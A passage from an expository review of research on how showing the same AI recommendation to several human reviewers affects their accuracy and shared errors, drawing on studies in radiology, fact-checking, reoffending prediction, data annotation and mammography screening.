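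Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort. They also cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse decisions they have invested in, and regret reversals more even when the outcome improves. Judging first may also have made disagreeing with the AI feel less worrying. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had judged first said they would ask a colleague in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for those who had seen the AI from the start. Both figures are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

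Sticking to an answer does less harm in a panel than in a single reviewer, provided that reviewers stick to different mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement among the radiologists using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 when the radiologists saw the recommendation first and 0.49 when they made a judgment first. This fits the idea that an early recommendation is a stronger shared influence, although higher agreement can also mean that more people are right.

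The order therefore affects the final votes less than it affects what the bank can do with the first votes. If the bank discards the first votes, it keeps only whatever resistance to wrong advice remains after the overseers see the AI's verdict, and little remained in Agudo's first experiment.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure a reviewer's skill at telling flawed changes from sound ones separately from their willingness to reject changes. Suppose one of the bank's reviewers rejects 80% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones, while a stricter reviewer rejects 90% of flawed changes and 34% of sound ones. The stricter reviewer catches more flaws only because they are more willing to reject any change.

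Let H be the share of flawed changes a reviewer rejects and F the share of sound changes the same reviewer rejects. These rates concern the software change, whereas h and f concern the AI's advice. The two measures are:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is 0.84. Both reviewers have a sensitivity of about 1.7, so they are equally good at telling flawed changes from sound ones. The first reviewer has a threshold of 0. The stricter reviewer has a lower threshold, about −0.4, and so needs less evidence before reporting a flaw.

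In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare two kinds of AI aid. A *recommendation-driven* aid gives an answer, while a *hypothesis-driven* aid only lets people explore the evidence for different possibilities. The 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. They received no AI help, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or the tools alone. The AI was right 70% of the time.

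None of the aids significantly changed sensitivity or overall accuracy compared with no help. But all three versions with a recommendation lowered the threshold, so people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The threshold fell by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and by about 0.2 in the other two versions. The hypothesis-driven aid did not significantly change the threshold, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

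Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because comparing accuracy alone would miss it. Whether it is harmful depends on where the threshold started. Without AI, it was about 1.16, so people were already very reluctant to say a theme was present. Even the largest drop left it well above zero. The recommendations may have moved people towards a more balanced threshold, and whether that is desirable depends on which mistakes do more harm.

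People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift, though their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, not professionals. Also, their sensitivity measure concerns the themes, so it does not directly show whether people could tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

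A shift in threshold matters more for a panel than for one person, because voting, like averaging, does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share. If flawed and sound changes are equally common, the first reviewer in the example is right 80% of the time and the stricter one 78%. By majority vote, nine independent reviewers like the first would wrongly reject 2% of sound changes, and nine like the stricter one would wrongly reject 16%. The stricter panel would miss fewer flaws, but its overall accuracy would be 92%, compared with 98% for the first panel.

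### Advice from several AI systems

People who see only one AI system's recommendation can't tell whether another system would disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested what happens when people see recommendations from several. In the study, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. Everyone answered first, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI systems, and then answered again. Each system was right in exactly 70% of cases, while people's first answers were right in 64%.

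People were more accurate with advice from three AI systems than from one on income (an average of 73.7% against 70.6%) and on dating (a median of 68% against 64%). Accuracy did not differ significantly on reoffending, and five systems were not significantly better than one on any subject. People may have gained from three systems without judging the advice any better, because a majority of three systems that make different errors can be more accurate than any one of them.

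Because participants answered before seeing the AI answers, Tsuchiya and Baba could calculate how often people switched to the AI majority's answer when it was correct and how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong. These figures give the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The table shows the figures for people who saw three systems.

| Prediction | All three agreed: hit rate | All three agreed: false alarm rate | Split two to one: hit rate | Split two to one: false alarm rate |
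|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People followed the systems much more often when the systems agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. On the reoffending and dating tasks, people followed wrong unanimous advice slightly more often than right unanimous advice. The false alarm rates are imprecise because the systems were rarely all wrong together, but the table shows little evidence that people could tell correct majorities from incorrect ones. For people who are right 64% of the time alone, the large-panel condition requires a false alarm rate below about 22%, and every rate in the table is above that.

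It was still sensible to give unanimous advice more weight, because the systems were more often right when they agreed. But the researchers had trained every system on the same 500 cases, so the systems could also agree merely because they shared training data.

A single dissenting system made people less likely to adopt the majority's answer. With five systems, people who had disagreed with the majority on reoffending switched to its answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 38% of the time when one system dissented. On dating, the figures were 65% and 42%. When the systems split three to two, seeing the advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, though such a narrow majority is also weak evidence.

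Some participants said they felt pressure to conform, and others said they treated the predictions as votes. Giving the systems human faces, names and a conversational style did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the predictions.

In the earlier example with three AI systems, each system advised only a third of the bank's reviewers. If all nine reviewers see all three verdicts instead, the verdicts are again a common source. Every reviewer can then notice when one system disagrees with the others, but if all three make the same mistake, it reaches every reviewer and is more persuasive than a single wrong verdict would be.

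### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help by finding evidence and leaving the conclusion to the reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups saw different parts of this output, and a tenth worked unaided. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

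Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. When the assistant's verdict would have been right, raters who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it would have been wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. The second difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the quotations made raters less accurate.

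Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than without help. The same was true of wrong verdicts shown with a confidence score. When raters saw only a verdict, their accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong was also lower than without help, but not significantly so. Explanations and confidence scores seem to have made wrong verdicts more convincing here, rather than helping raters spot the mistakes.

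Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", or search results without selected quotations. Neither format helped when the assistant was right or hurt when it was wrong, possibly because raters ignored them.

Quotations probably help because a rater can read them and disagree with the assistant. Jain and colleagues point out that the assistant's evidence may have been sound even when its verdict was wrong, so the comparison does not show what happens when the evidence is misleading. At the bank, an AI that highlights suspicious lines of code without recommending a decision would still be a common source for all nine reviewers. If it did not highlight the faulty line, they might all look in the wrong place and make the same omission error.

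The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all test sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence score, made raters less accurate. A design that helps new reviewers may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later, so the bank would need to keep testing it.

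Better designs can also do little to help when the AI is much more accurate than people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even reviewers who always knew whether to trust the AI could have corrected no more than that share.

### What the difference means for a panel

Of these designs, showing evidence without a verdict has the best support for helping people tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. It made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong, at least until they became practised. Buçinca's results suggest that making people commit to an answer first might do the same on some tasks, but the veterinary radiologists who did this seemed just to take less advice overall. Unanimous AI advice and adding reasoning to a verdict each had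 a larger effect in the opposite direction, making people take more advice.

Encouraging reviewers to overrule the AI more often would not necessarily help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people adjusted 64% of an algorithm's recommendations with small errors and 60% of those with large errors. They also made smaller adjustments when the errors were large.

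The DeepMind figures show how much a panel depends on its raters' ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues found no significant overall change in accuracy when raters saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together. If the gain on right verdicts exactly cancelled the loss on wrong ones, raters were right on about 39% of the sentences the assistant got wrong. The table uses that estimate for a panel of nine raters. It assumes that their errors are independent among the sentences the assistant got right, and also among those it got wrong.

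| What raters see | One rater, assistant right | One rater, assistant wrong | One rater overall | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% | 67% | 86% |
| Quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% | 91% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | 39% (estimate) | 67% | 70% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict makes an individual rater no more or less accurate than having no help, but it lowers a panel's accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

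Real panels gain less from voting than the table suggests, because some sentences are hard for everyone. When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, individual ratings of the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five raters with that individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time. In the first round, majority votes of unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the same sentences, but raters had practised between rounds, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the quotations.

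Changing only how much people follow advice can also help a panel. Judging first lowered the veterinary radiologists' accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when it was wrong. Under the same independence assumption, the majority of a panel of nine would almost always be right when the AI was right, whether they judged before or after seeing its advice, so the two-point loss would barely affect the panel's accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the four-point gain would raise the majority's accuracy from 77% to 84%. With only 19 radiologists, however, the four-point gain could be due to chance.

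## Experiments on groups whose members see the same AI recommendation

Researchers can simulate a panel by counting the answers of people who decided alone as votes, but only an experiment with real groups can show whether colleagues catch one another's mistakes. Few researchers have run one. Skitka wrote in her report to NASA that virtually all research on automation bias had studied people working in isolation. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) said much the same of research on AI advice in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* The direct evidence comes mainly from students in a flight simulator, online workers who predicted reoffending in small groups, and crowds who labelled text.

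### Two people watching one automated aid

Skitka first measured how an automated aid affects a person working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering the red zone. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18, so the aid caused nearly all of these omission errors. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84.

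In a second experiment, 144 students flew as 48 solo flyers and 48 two-person crews. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Crews did not differ significantly from solo flyers on either count. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

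If a solo flyer misses 1.85 of six events, two people who notice things independently should both miss only about 0.6 of them. With 48 crews of each kind, Skitka would very probably have detected a difference that large, but she could have missed a smaller benefit, such as half an event per crew. The co-pilots also had sums to do and could act only through the pilot, so crews with a less busy second member might have done better.

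In a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors. The study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it does not show whether crews make fewer errors than one pilot would.

Skitka also varied the training. Participants who learned they could check the aid's directives followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those who learned they must check followed 3.31. Participants who heard an explanation of omission and commission errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference. Nothing she tried reduced omission errors, the kind the bank's reviewers would mostly make after a mistaken "approve".

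### Relying on a partner to check

People tend to work less hard when they share responsibility for a result, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In research by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. But company can also improve performance, so a partner might make people more careful. Skitka describes a 1920 experiment in which 93% of participants thought of more word associations in company than alone.

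Loafing alone could explain why Skitka's crews did no better than individuals. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events catches 69% of them, and two such people working independently would together catch about 90%. If having a partner lowered each person's rate to 44%, the pair would catch only 69%, the same as one person working alone.

In an experiment that Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, thirty-six people did three tasks like those in a chemical plant's control room, including cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. Some were solely responsible for the checks, and others shared them with a partner. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments that also compared people working alone with people working in teams, and tested whether feedback on individual performance reduces loafing.

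When the automation almost never fails, a skipped check rarely has consequences, so each partner can skip checks for months without learning that the other has been skipping them too. Any organisation that has two people check the same thing takes this risk, including breast screening programmes in which two readers examine each image.

A reviewer on the bank's panel who doesn't read the file because eight colleagues will read it can rely only on the AI's verdict, so loafing raises the copying rate. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer working alone is right on 70% of items. Three reviewers who each copy the AI one time in ten would outvote it on 69% of its mistakes, while nine who each copy it half the time would outvote it on only 17%. If expanding the panel from three to nine people increased copying that much, the bank would pay six more salaries and catch far fewer of the AI's errors.

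Two people can also miss the same event without either of them loafing. If both rely on the aid's alerts to decide when to look, neither looks when there is no alert. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to record how often and when each person checks the gauges. If people are loafing, they should check less often with a partner than alone. If both are relying on the aid, they should check as often as they do alone, but neglect the gauges at the same moments as their partner. Feedback on how much each person checks should reduce loafing, but it would not help anyone know when to look.

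### Groups that discuss the recommendation

In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, people recruited on Mechanical Turk predicted whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The defendants' profiles and outcomes came from real records. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, and another 233 worked in 92 groups that started with three members each. Each group discussed every case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. After eight practice cases with feedback, each individual or group judged six new ones, with a bonus of 40 cents for each correct prediction.

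Groups agreed with COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Groups were not significantly more or less accurate than individuals.

Those two results are consistent because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases. If groups followed it ten percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong, they would gain 5.7 points of accuracy from the cases it got right and lose 4.3 from the cases it got wrong, a net gain of about 1.3. With the bank's AI, which is right 85% of the time, the same change would add seven points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how accurate groups would be with a good AI, but better evidence that talking to colleagues did not make people more selective about which advice they followed.

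The groups' greater reliance may come partly from arithmetic, because a group magnifies whatever most of its members already lean towards. If each person would independently follow a wrong recommendation 60% of the time, the majority follows it 65% of the time in a group of three and 73% in a group of nine. If each person would follow it only 40% of the time, the figures are 35% and 27%. Comparing the real groups with the majority answers of trios assembled from people who worked alone would show how much of the difference came from discussion.

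Judging from the chat logs, it seems that discussion did play a part. Some members started from the COMPAS prediction when forming their own first opinion, and some groups that couldn't agree used it as a tiebreaker. When a group does this, the recommendation counts more than once, because it has already influenced the members separately before it settles their disagreement.

Two of the selective reviewers from the earlier example are each right 80.2% of the time when the AI is right and 56% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI's verdict settles every disagreement between them, they overrule a wrong verdict only when both reject it. They then catch 31% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 56% for one of them working alone. With an AI that is right on 85% of items, the pair is still more accurate overall than the lone reviewer, at 86.4% compared with 76.6%, because it almost never rejects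 a correct verdict. With an AI as inaccurate as COMPAS was on these cases, the pair would be right 68% of the time and the lone reviewer 70%.

Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation. An organisation could treat high confidence as a sign that a dissenting panel deserves attention, but only if panels are less confident when they accept a wrong recommendation. The students in Zurich grew more confident as their answers converged, whether or not they were right, so that condition needs testing before anyone relies on confidence.

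Chiang and colleagues also examined whether mixing people who think differently helps. During recruitment, they measured how much each person's unaided predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. Groups whose members differed more in these ways relied on COMPAS significantly less than similar-minded groups, but were no more accurate. Diversity seems to have made these groups harder to persuade in general, without making them better at spotting bad advice.

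When a group follows a biased tool, its mistakes affect some people more than others. In the cases that Chiang and colleagues used, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, and for 11.1% of the white defendants who did not. Groups' accuracy was still more equal across the two races than individuals' accuracy. However, a panel could be equally accurate for both races even if most of its errors about Black defendants were false alarms and most of its errors about white defendants were misses.

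Two features of the experiment limit what the bank can learn from it. Assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved anyone who waited more than five minutes for a group into the individual condition. The tasks also differ. Participants in a chatroom can't prove to each other that a stranger will reoffend, but a reviewer who finds a faulty line of code can show it to the others, so discussion may correct more of the AI's mistakes at the bank than it did in the experiment.

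### A language model as devil's advocate

Because groups had followed AI advice more than individuals did, the same team tried adding an LLM devil's advocate to argue against the advice. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), participants again predicted reoffending, but this time they made their own predictions before seeing the AI's. They then discussed the case as a group and voted again, and the majority vote became the group's decision. The study had 350 participants in 120 groups, and each group judged eight cases.

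The researchers deliberately trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. As a result, it was right on only 37.5% of the experiment's cases involving such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included no such defendants, so participants had no chance to discover the weakness.

In four of the five conditions, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo played devil's advocate. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the view most members had first held, and it either posed three short challenges at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion. In the fifth condition, groups talked among themselves.

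Only the version of the advocate that argued against the AI and replied throughout significantly improved accuracy compared with having no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. It only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and its confidence interval ran from almost zero to twice the estimate. The researchers compared four versions with the control groups, so even if none worked, there was up to a one in five chance that at least one would reach significance.

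The advocate's effect on shared error is even less certain. None of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The accuracy gain came mainly from the kinds of cases the AI had seen in training, and the advocate did not reliably help on the kind where the AI performed worst. Groups with an advocate that replied throughout followed wrong advice somewhat less often than groups with one that only opened the discussion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.063).

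One reason may be that the advocate had no information the group lacked. It had the defendant's profile and the AI's prediction, but nothing about how the researchers had trained the AI. It produced objections to the AI's right predictions as well as its wrong ones, so it could help only if the members could tell a good objection from a bad one. In the version that worked best, its objections lengthened the discussions by about 200 words on average. But some of its comments were repetitive or were questions about facts that weren't in the file, and some groups decided to ignore it.

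A current model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, which could help the bank when the AI is wrong and hurt it when the AI is right. In DeepMind's experiment, wrong verdicts became more convincing when the assistant's reasoning came with them. The bank would also be adding a second common source. If the advocate was built on a model similar to the AI that checked the code, it might miss the same flaw.

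Participants who had the most effective advocate rated their own performance lowest of the five conditions. They also scored the usefulness of their teammates' contributions at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Buçinca's participants likewise tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. A bank that chose its procedure by surveying its reviewers might therefore abandon the one that worked.

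The usual alternative is to ask a member of the group to play devil's advocate. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research showing that such an advocate lacks authenticity and can lose the group's acceptance. It tests a chatbot in groups where some members have more power than others, and measures how safe people feel, whether they voice their opinions and how satisfied they are. These outcomes matter to a junior reviewer who doubts an "approve" recommendation that a senior colleague supports, but they don't show whether the group's decisions become more accurate.

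### Annotators who never meet

People who label data for AI developers work much like the bank's reviewers, who vote in separate rooms. These annotators read a text and choose which labels apply to it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied what happens when all the annotators of a text see the same suggestions from a language model.

The study mainly used 200 excerpts from conversations held in New York about vaccination and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five online workers labeled each excerpt separately, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some online workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form. Another group saw labels chosen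 by Meta's Llama 3.1.

The table shows how many of the model's labels the annotators also chose. The middle column gives the range across the three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions. The figures for annotators who saw no suggestions are based on GPT-4's labels.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
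| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

All five annotators agreed most often when the labels were already highlighted. In that condition, they agreed on 38% of GPT-4's labels, nearly five times as many as without suggestions.

The suggestions also changed how common one motive for vaccination appeared to be. Without them, the annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, they applied it to 19, and it tied for the second most common. A health department using the second set of labels might conclude that residents wanted more statistics, even though the annotators who worked without suggestions had rarely found data mentioned as a motive.

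These annotators do not seem to have been careless. They spent 66 to 91 seconds on each excerpt when they saw suggestions, compared with 54 seconds when they didn't, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They were no more likely to fail questions that tested their understanding of the task. But the researchers had built those questions from cases on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, so the questions could not show whether people's judgment had shifted on doubtful excerpts, where advice can have the most influence. The annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident.

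It is hard to say whether the labels became better or worse. Judging whether a remark expresses mistrust of vaccines takes some interpretation, and when Schroeder and colleagues gave the same excerpts to 15 people beforehand, they showed only low to moderate agreement, so the unaided crowd's labels are not a dependable standard. The researchers think newcomers may have learned how to do a complicated task from the suggestions, which would make some of the change an improvement. They also caution that specialists, or members of the community concerned, might resist the suggestions more than online workers did.

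### Why more agreement is not more accuracy

Organisations often treat agreement as a sign of quality. Researchers routinely report a measure of agreement when they label texts, such as the kappa that Fogliato and colleagues used for the veterinary radiologists. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing everyone the same suggestions automatically raises such measures. Higher agreement is an improvement only if the model's suggestions are more correct than the judgments they replace.

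In the opinion-leader model, agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose reviewers are right on 70% of items when they work alone, their errors are independent, and sound and flawed changes are equally common. The bank gives them an AI that picks verdicts at random, and they copy it half the time.

| Advice | One reviewer is right | Two reviewers agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
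| None | 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 77.5% | 71.5% | 0.43 |
| AI that picks at random | 60% | 64.5% | 0.29 |

The random AI makes reviewers less accurate but more likely to agree. An auditor who saw only that kappa had risen from 0.16 to 0.29 would think the advice had helped. But advice that all the reviewers see makes their answers more alike whether it is right or wrong. To learn whether accuracy has also risen, the bank has to compare the votes with something the AI did not influence, such as whether the software later failed.

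### When advised reviewers supply the answers for testing the AI

The problem gets worse when people use the advised votes to measure the AI itself. Developers commonly test a model by comparing its answers with the labels that a majority of human annotators chose. Schroeder and colleagues scored both models this way using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the human ones with the share of the human labels that the model found.

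GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average and Llama scored 0.44 against the unaided crowd's labels. Each model scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. The researchers scored the same model labels both times, so the increase came from differences in the human labels. On "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

Using a different model to supply the suggestions might not solve this. When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as the right answers, Llama scored 0.62, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided crowd. Using labels from a crowd that had seen GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably raise Llama's score too. The models may have agreed because both understood the labels better than the crowd did, or because both misread them in the same way, and the scores aren't enough to determine which.

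The bank could make this mistake if it estimated its AI's accuracy by counting how often the AI matched the panel's majority. The table compares two panels of nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time on their own. One panel votes without advice, and the other copies the AI half the time.

| AI's true accuracy | Apparent accuracy, judged by the unaided panel | Apparent accuracy, judged by the advised panel |
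|---|---|---|
| 85% | 78% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% |

The unaided panel underrates the good AI, because some of their disagreements come from the panel's own mistakes. But it recognises that an AI with 50% accuracy is worthless. The advised panel rates that AI at 91%, because on most of the items the AI gets wrong, enough reviewers copy its answer to form a majority.

An organisation may have people review a model's answers, store the approved answers as correct and later use them as test data. Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody would defend this practice if it were stated plainly, but those who run the test may not know that the reviewers saw a suggestion. To avoid this, the organisation could record what was on the screen with each vote and keep a set of items that reviewers always judge without advice.

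### The measurement that is missing

None of these experiments measured how strongly a shared recommendation correlates the errors of people who vote separately. Researchers could measure this by having many reviewers judge the same cases, some with the AI's verdict and some without, and publishing the share of each group that got each case wrong.

Those shares are enough to calculate the correlation. If 30% of reviewers are wrong on every case, two randomly chosen reviewers are both wrong on 9% of cases, as expected if their errors are independent. If reviewers instead copy an 85%-accurate AI half the time, 15% of them are wrong on the cases the AI gets right, and 65% are wrong on the cases it gets wrong. The average is 22.5%, so two reviewers would both be wrong on 5.1% of cases if their errors were independent, but they are both wrong on 8.3%. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is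 the covariance of their errors, which equals the variance of the share of wrong reviewers from case to case.

If reviewers without advice also err more often on some cases than on others, the researchers can attribute to the AI only the extra covariance in the advised reviewers' errors.

Each existing experiment falls short of this. Skitka reported the number of errors per crew, so readers can't tell whether different crews failed on the same events. Chiang and colleagues (2023) required each group to give a single agreed answer, so there were no separate final votes to compare. Schroeder and colleagues collected separate votes, with and without advice, but had no independent record of the right labels. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had everything required, but included only 28 experts and 20 images.

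Data from the devil's advocate experiment might give a first estimate. Chiang and colleagues drew their cases from a pool of 32 defendants whose outcomes were known, and the accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about 14 of them. Because 350 people judged eight cases each, every defendant received almost 90 first votes and almost as many votes after the AI's prediction and the discussion. A reanalysis could compare how errors clustered before and after. It couldn't fully separate the effect of the prediction from that of the discussion, because both came between the two votes, but comparing only members of different groups would at least avoid comparing people who had talked to each other. Forecasting tournaments could also provide data, because they record everyone's numerical forecasts and the outcomes.

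In a new experiment, the number of AI mistakes would matter more than the number of reviewers. Each mistake provides only one observation of whether a wrong verdict misleads most of a panel, however many reviewers are on it. If a panel's majority follows the AI on half of its mistakes, an experiment with six mistakes would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 100 mistakes, the standard error would be five points. An AI that is right 85% of the time makes 100 mistakes in roughly 670 cases. That is a lot for an experiment, but a large organisation that keeps its records may handle that many in a few months.

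## Evidence and rules from working practice

Radiologists in breast screening programmes read hundreds of thousands of scans, usually with two radiologists per scan. If the programmes kept the right records, they could measure whether two radiologists who see the same AI output miss the same cancers. Trials so far show that AI helps radiologists find more cancers, but provide little evidence about these shared misses. Forecasting and proposal screening offer different clues, and courts and regulators affect how freely reviewers can disagree with an AI.

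### Two radiologists and one AI

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A cancer therefore reaches the conference unless both radiologists miss it.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, in a study called PRAIM. For each scan, a radiologist could use ordinary software or a viewer with an AI system from Vara, a company that employs some of the study's authors. The AI gave two kinds of advice at different moments:

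- It tagged 57% of scans as "normal". Radiologists could see the tag in their list of scans before they opened the images, so this was a case of recommendation first.
- It considered 1.5% of scans highly suspicious. If a radiologist called one of these unsuspicious, an alert appeared, marked the suspicious region and asked for a second look. This was a case of judgment first.

The second radiologist saw the AI's output only if they had also chosen the AI viewer. Both radiologists used the viewer for 107,769 women, and only one used it for 152,970.

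Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust these figures heavily because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left a larger share of the cancers in the comparison group.

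The alerts probably account for much of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They dismissed the other 52%, so they were not accepting every alert automatically. Nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed alerts were right.

The "normal" tags are more worrying, because a wrong one can lead both readers to make the same omission error. The published counts allow a rough check, since the AI also assessed the comparison group's scans without showing anyone the results. Among women whose scans the AI tagged normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 women when neither reader used the AI viewer, and 20 in 154,891 when at least one did. At the first group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the second group. Radiologists who used the AI may therefore have missed some cancers that others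 would have caught.

That gap of 16 is only just larger than chance would produce, and the raw counts don't adjust for differences between the groups. Radiologists sent about 5% of these scans to a consensus conference in both groups, so the tags didn't make them noticeably less suspicious. Even if the tags caused the whole gap, the alerts helped radiologists find far more cancers than the tags led them to miss.

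### What a second reader adds

An example shows why it matters whether one radiologist or both see the AI's output. Suppose that without AI, two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers, independently, so both miss the same 4%. Suppose also that seeing a wrong "normal" tag raises a radiologist's miss rate to 50%, and seeing an alert lowers it to 10%.

| Who sees the AI's output | Both miss a cancer tagged "normal" | Both miss a cancer with an alert |
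|---|---|---|
| Neither reader | 4% | 4% |
| One reader | 10% | 2% |
| Both readers | 25% | 1% |

Showing the AI's output to the second reader as well reduces misses by one percentage point on cancers with an alert, but increases them by 15 points on cancers wrongly tagged "normal". With these invented rates, this would reduce total misses only if the AI gave an alert for more than 15 cancers for every one it tagged "normal". A programme could instead show the alerts to both readers and the tags to only one.

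PRAIM could have tested this by comparing women for whom one reader used the AI with women for whom both did, but its main comparison combines the two groups. Even a separate comparison would be hard to interpret, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI. The detection figures also exclude cancers that both readers missed. These are found later, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for them after two to three years.

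### A trial that also changed the number of readers

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). Radiologists in the AI group also had the system's output as decision support while reading.

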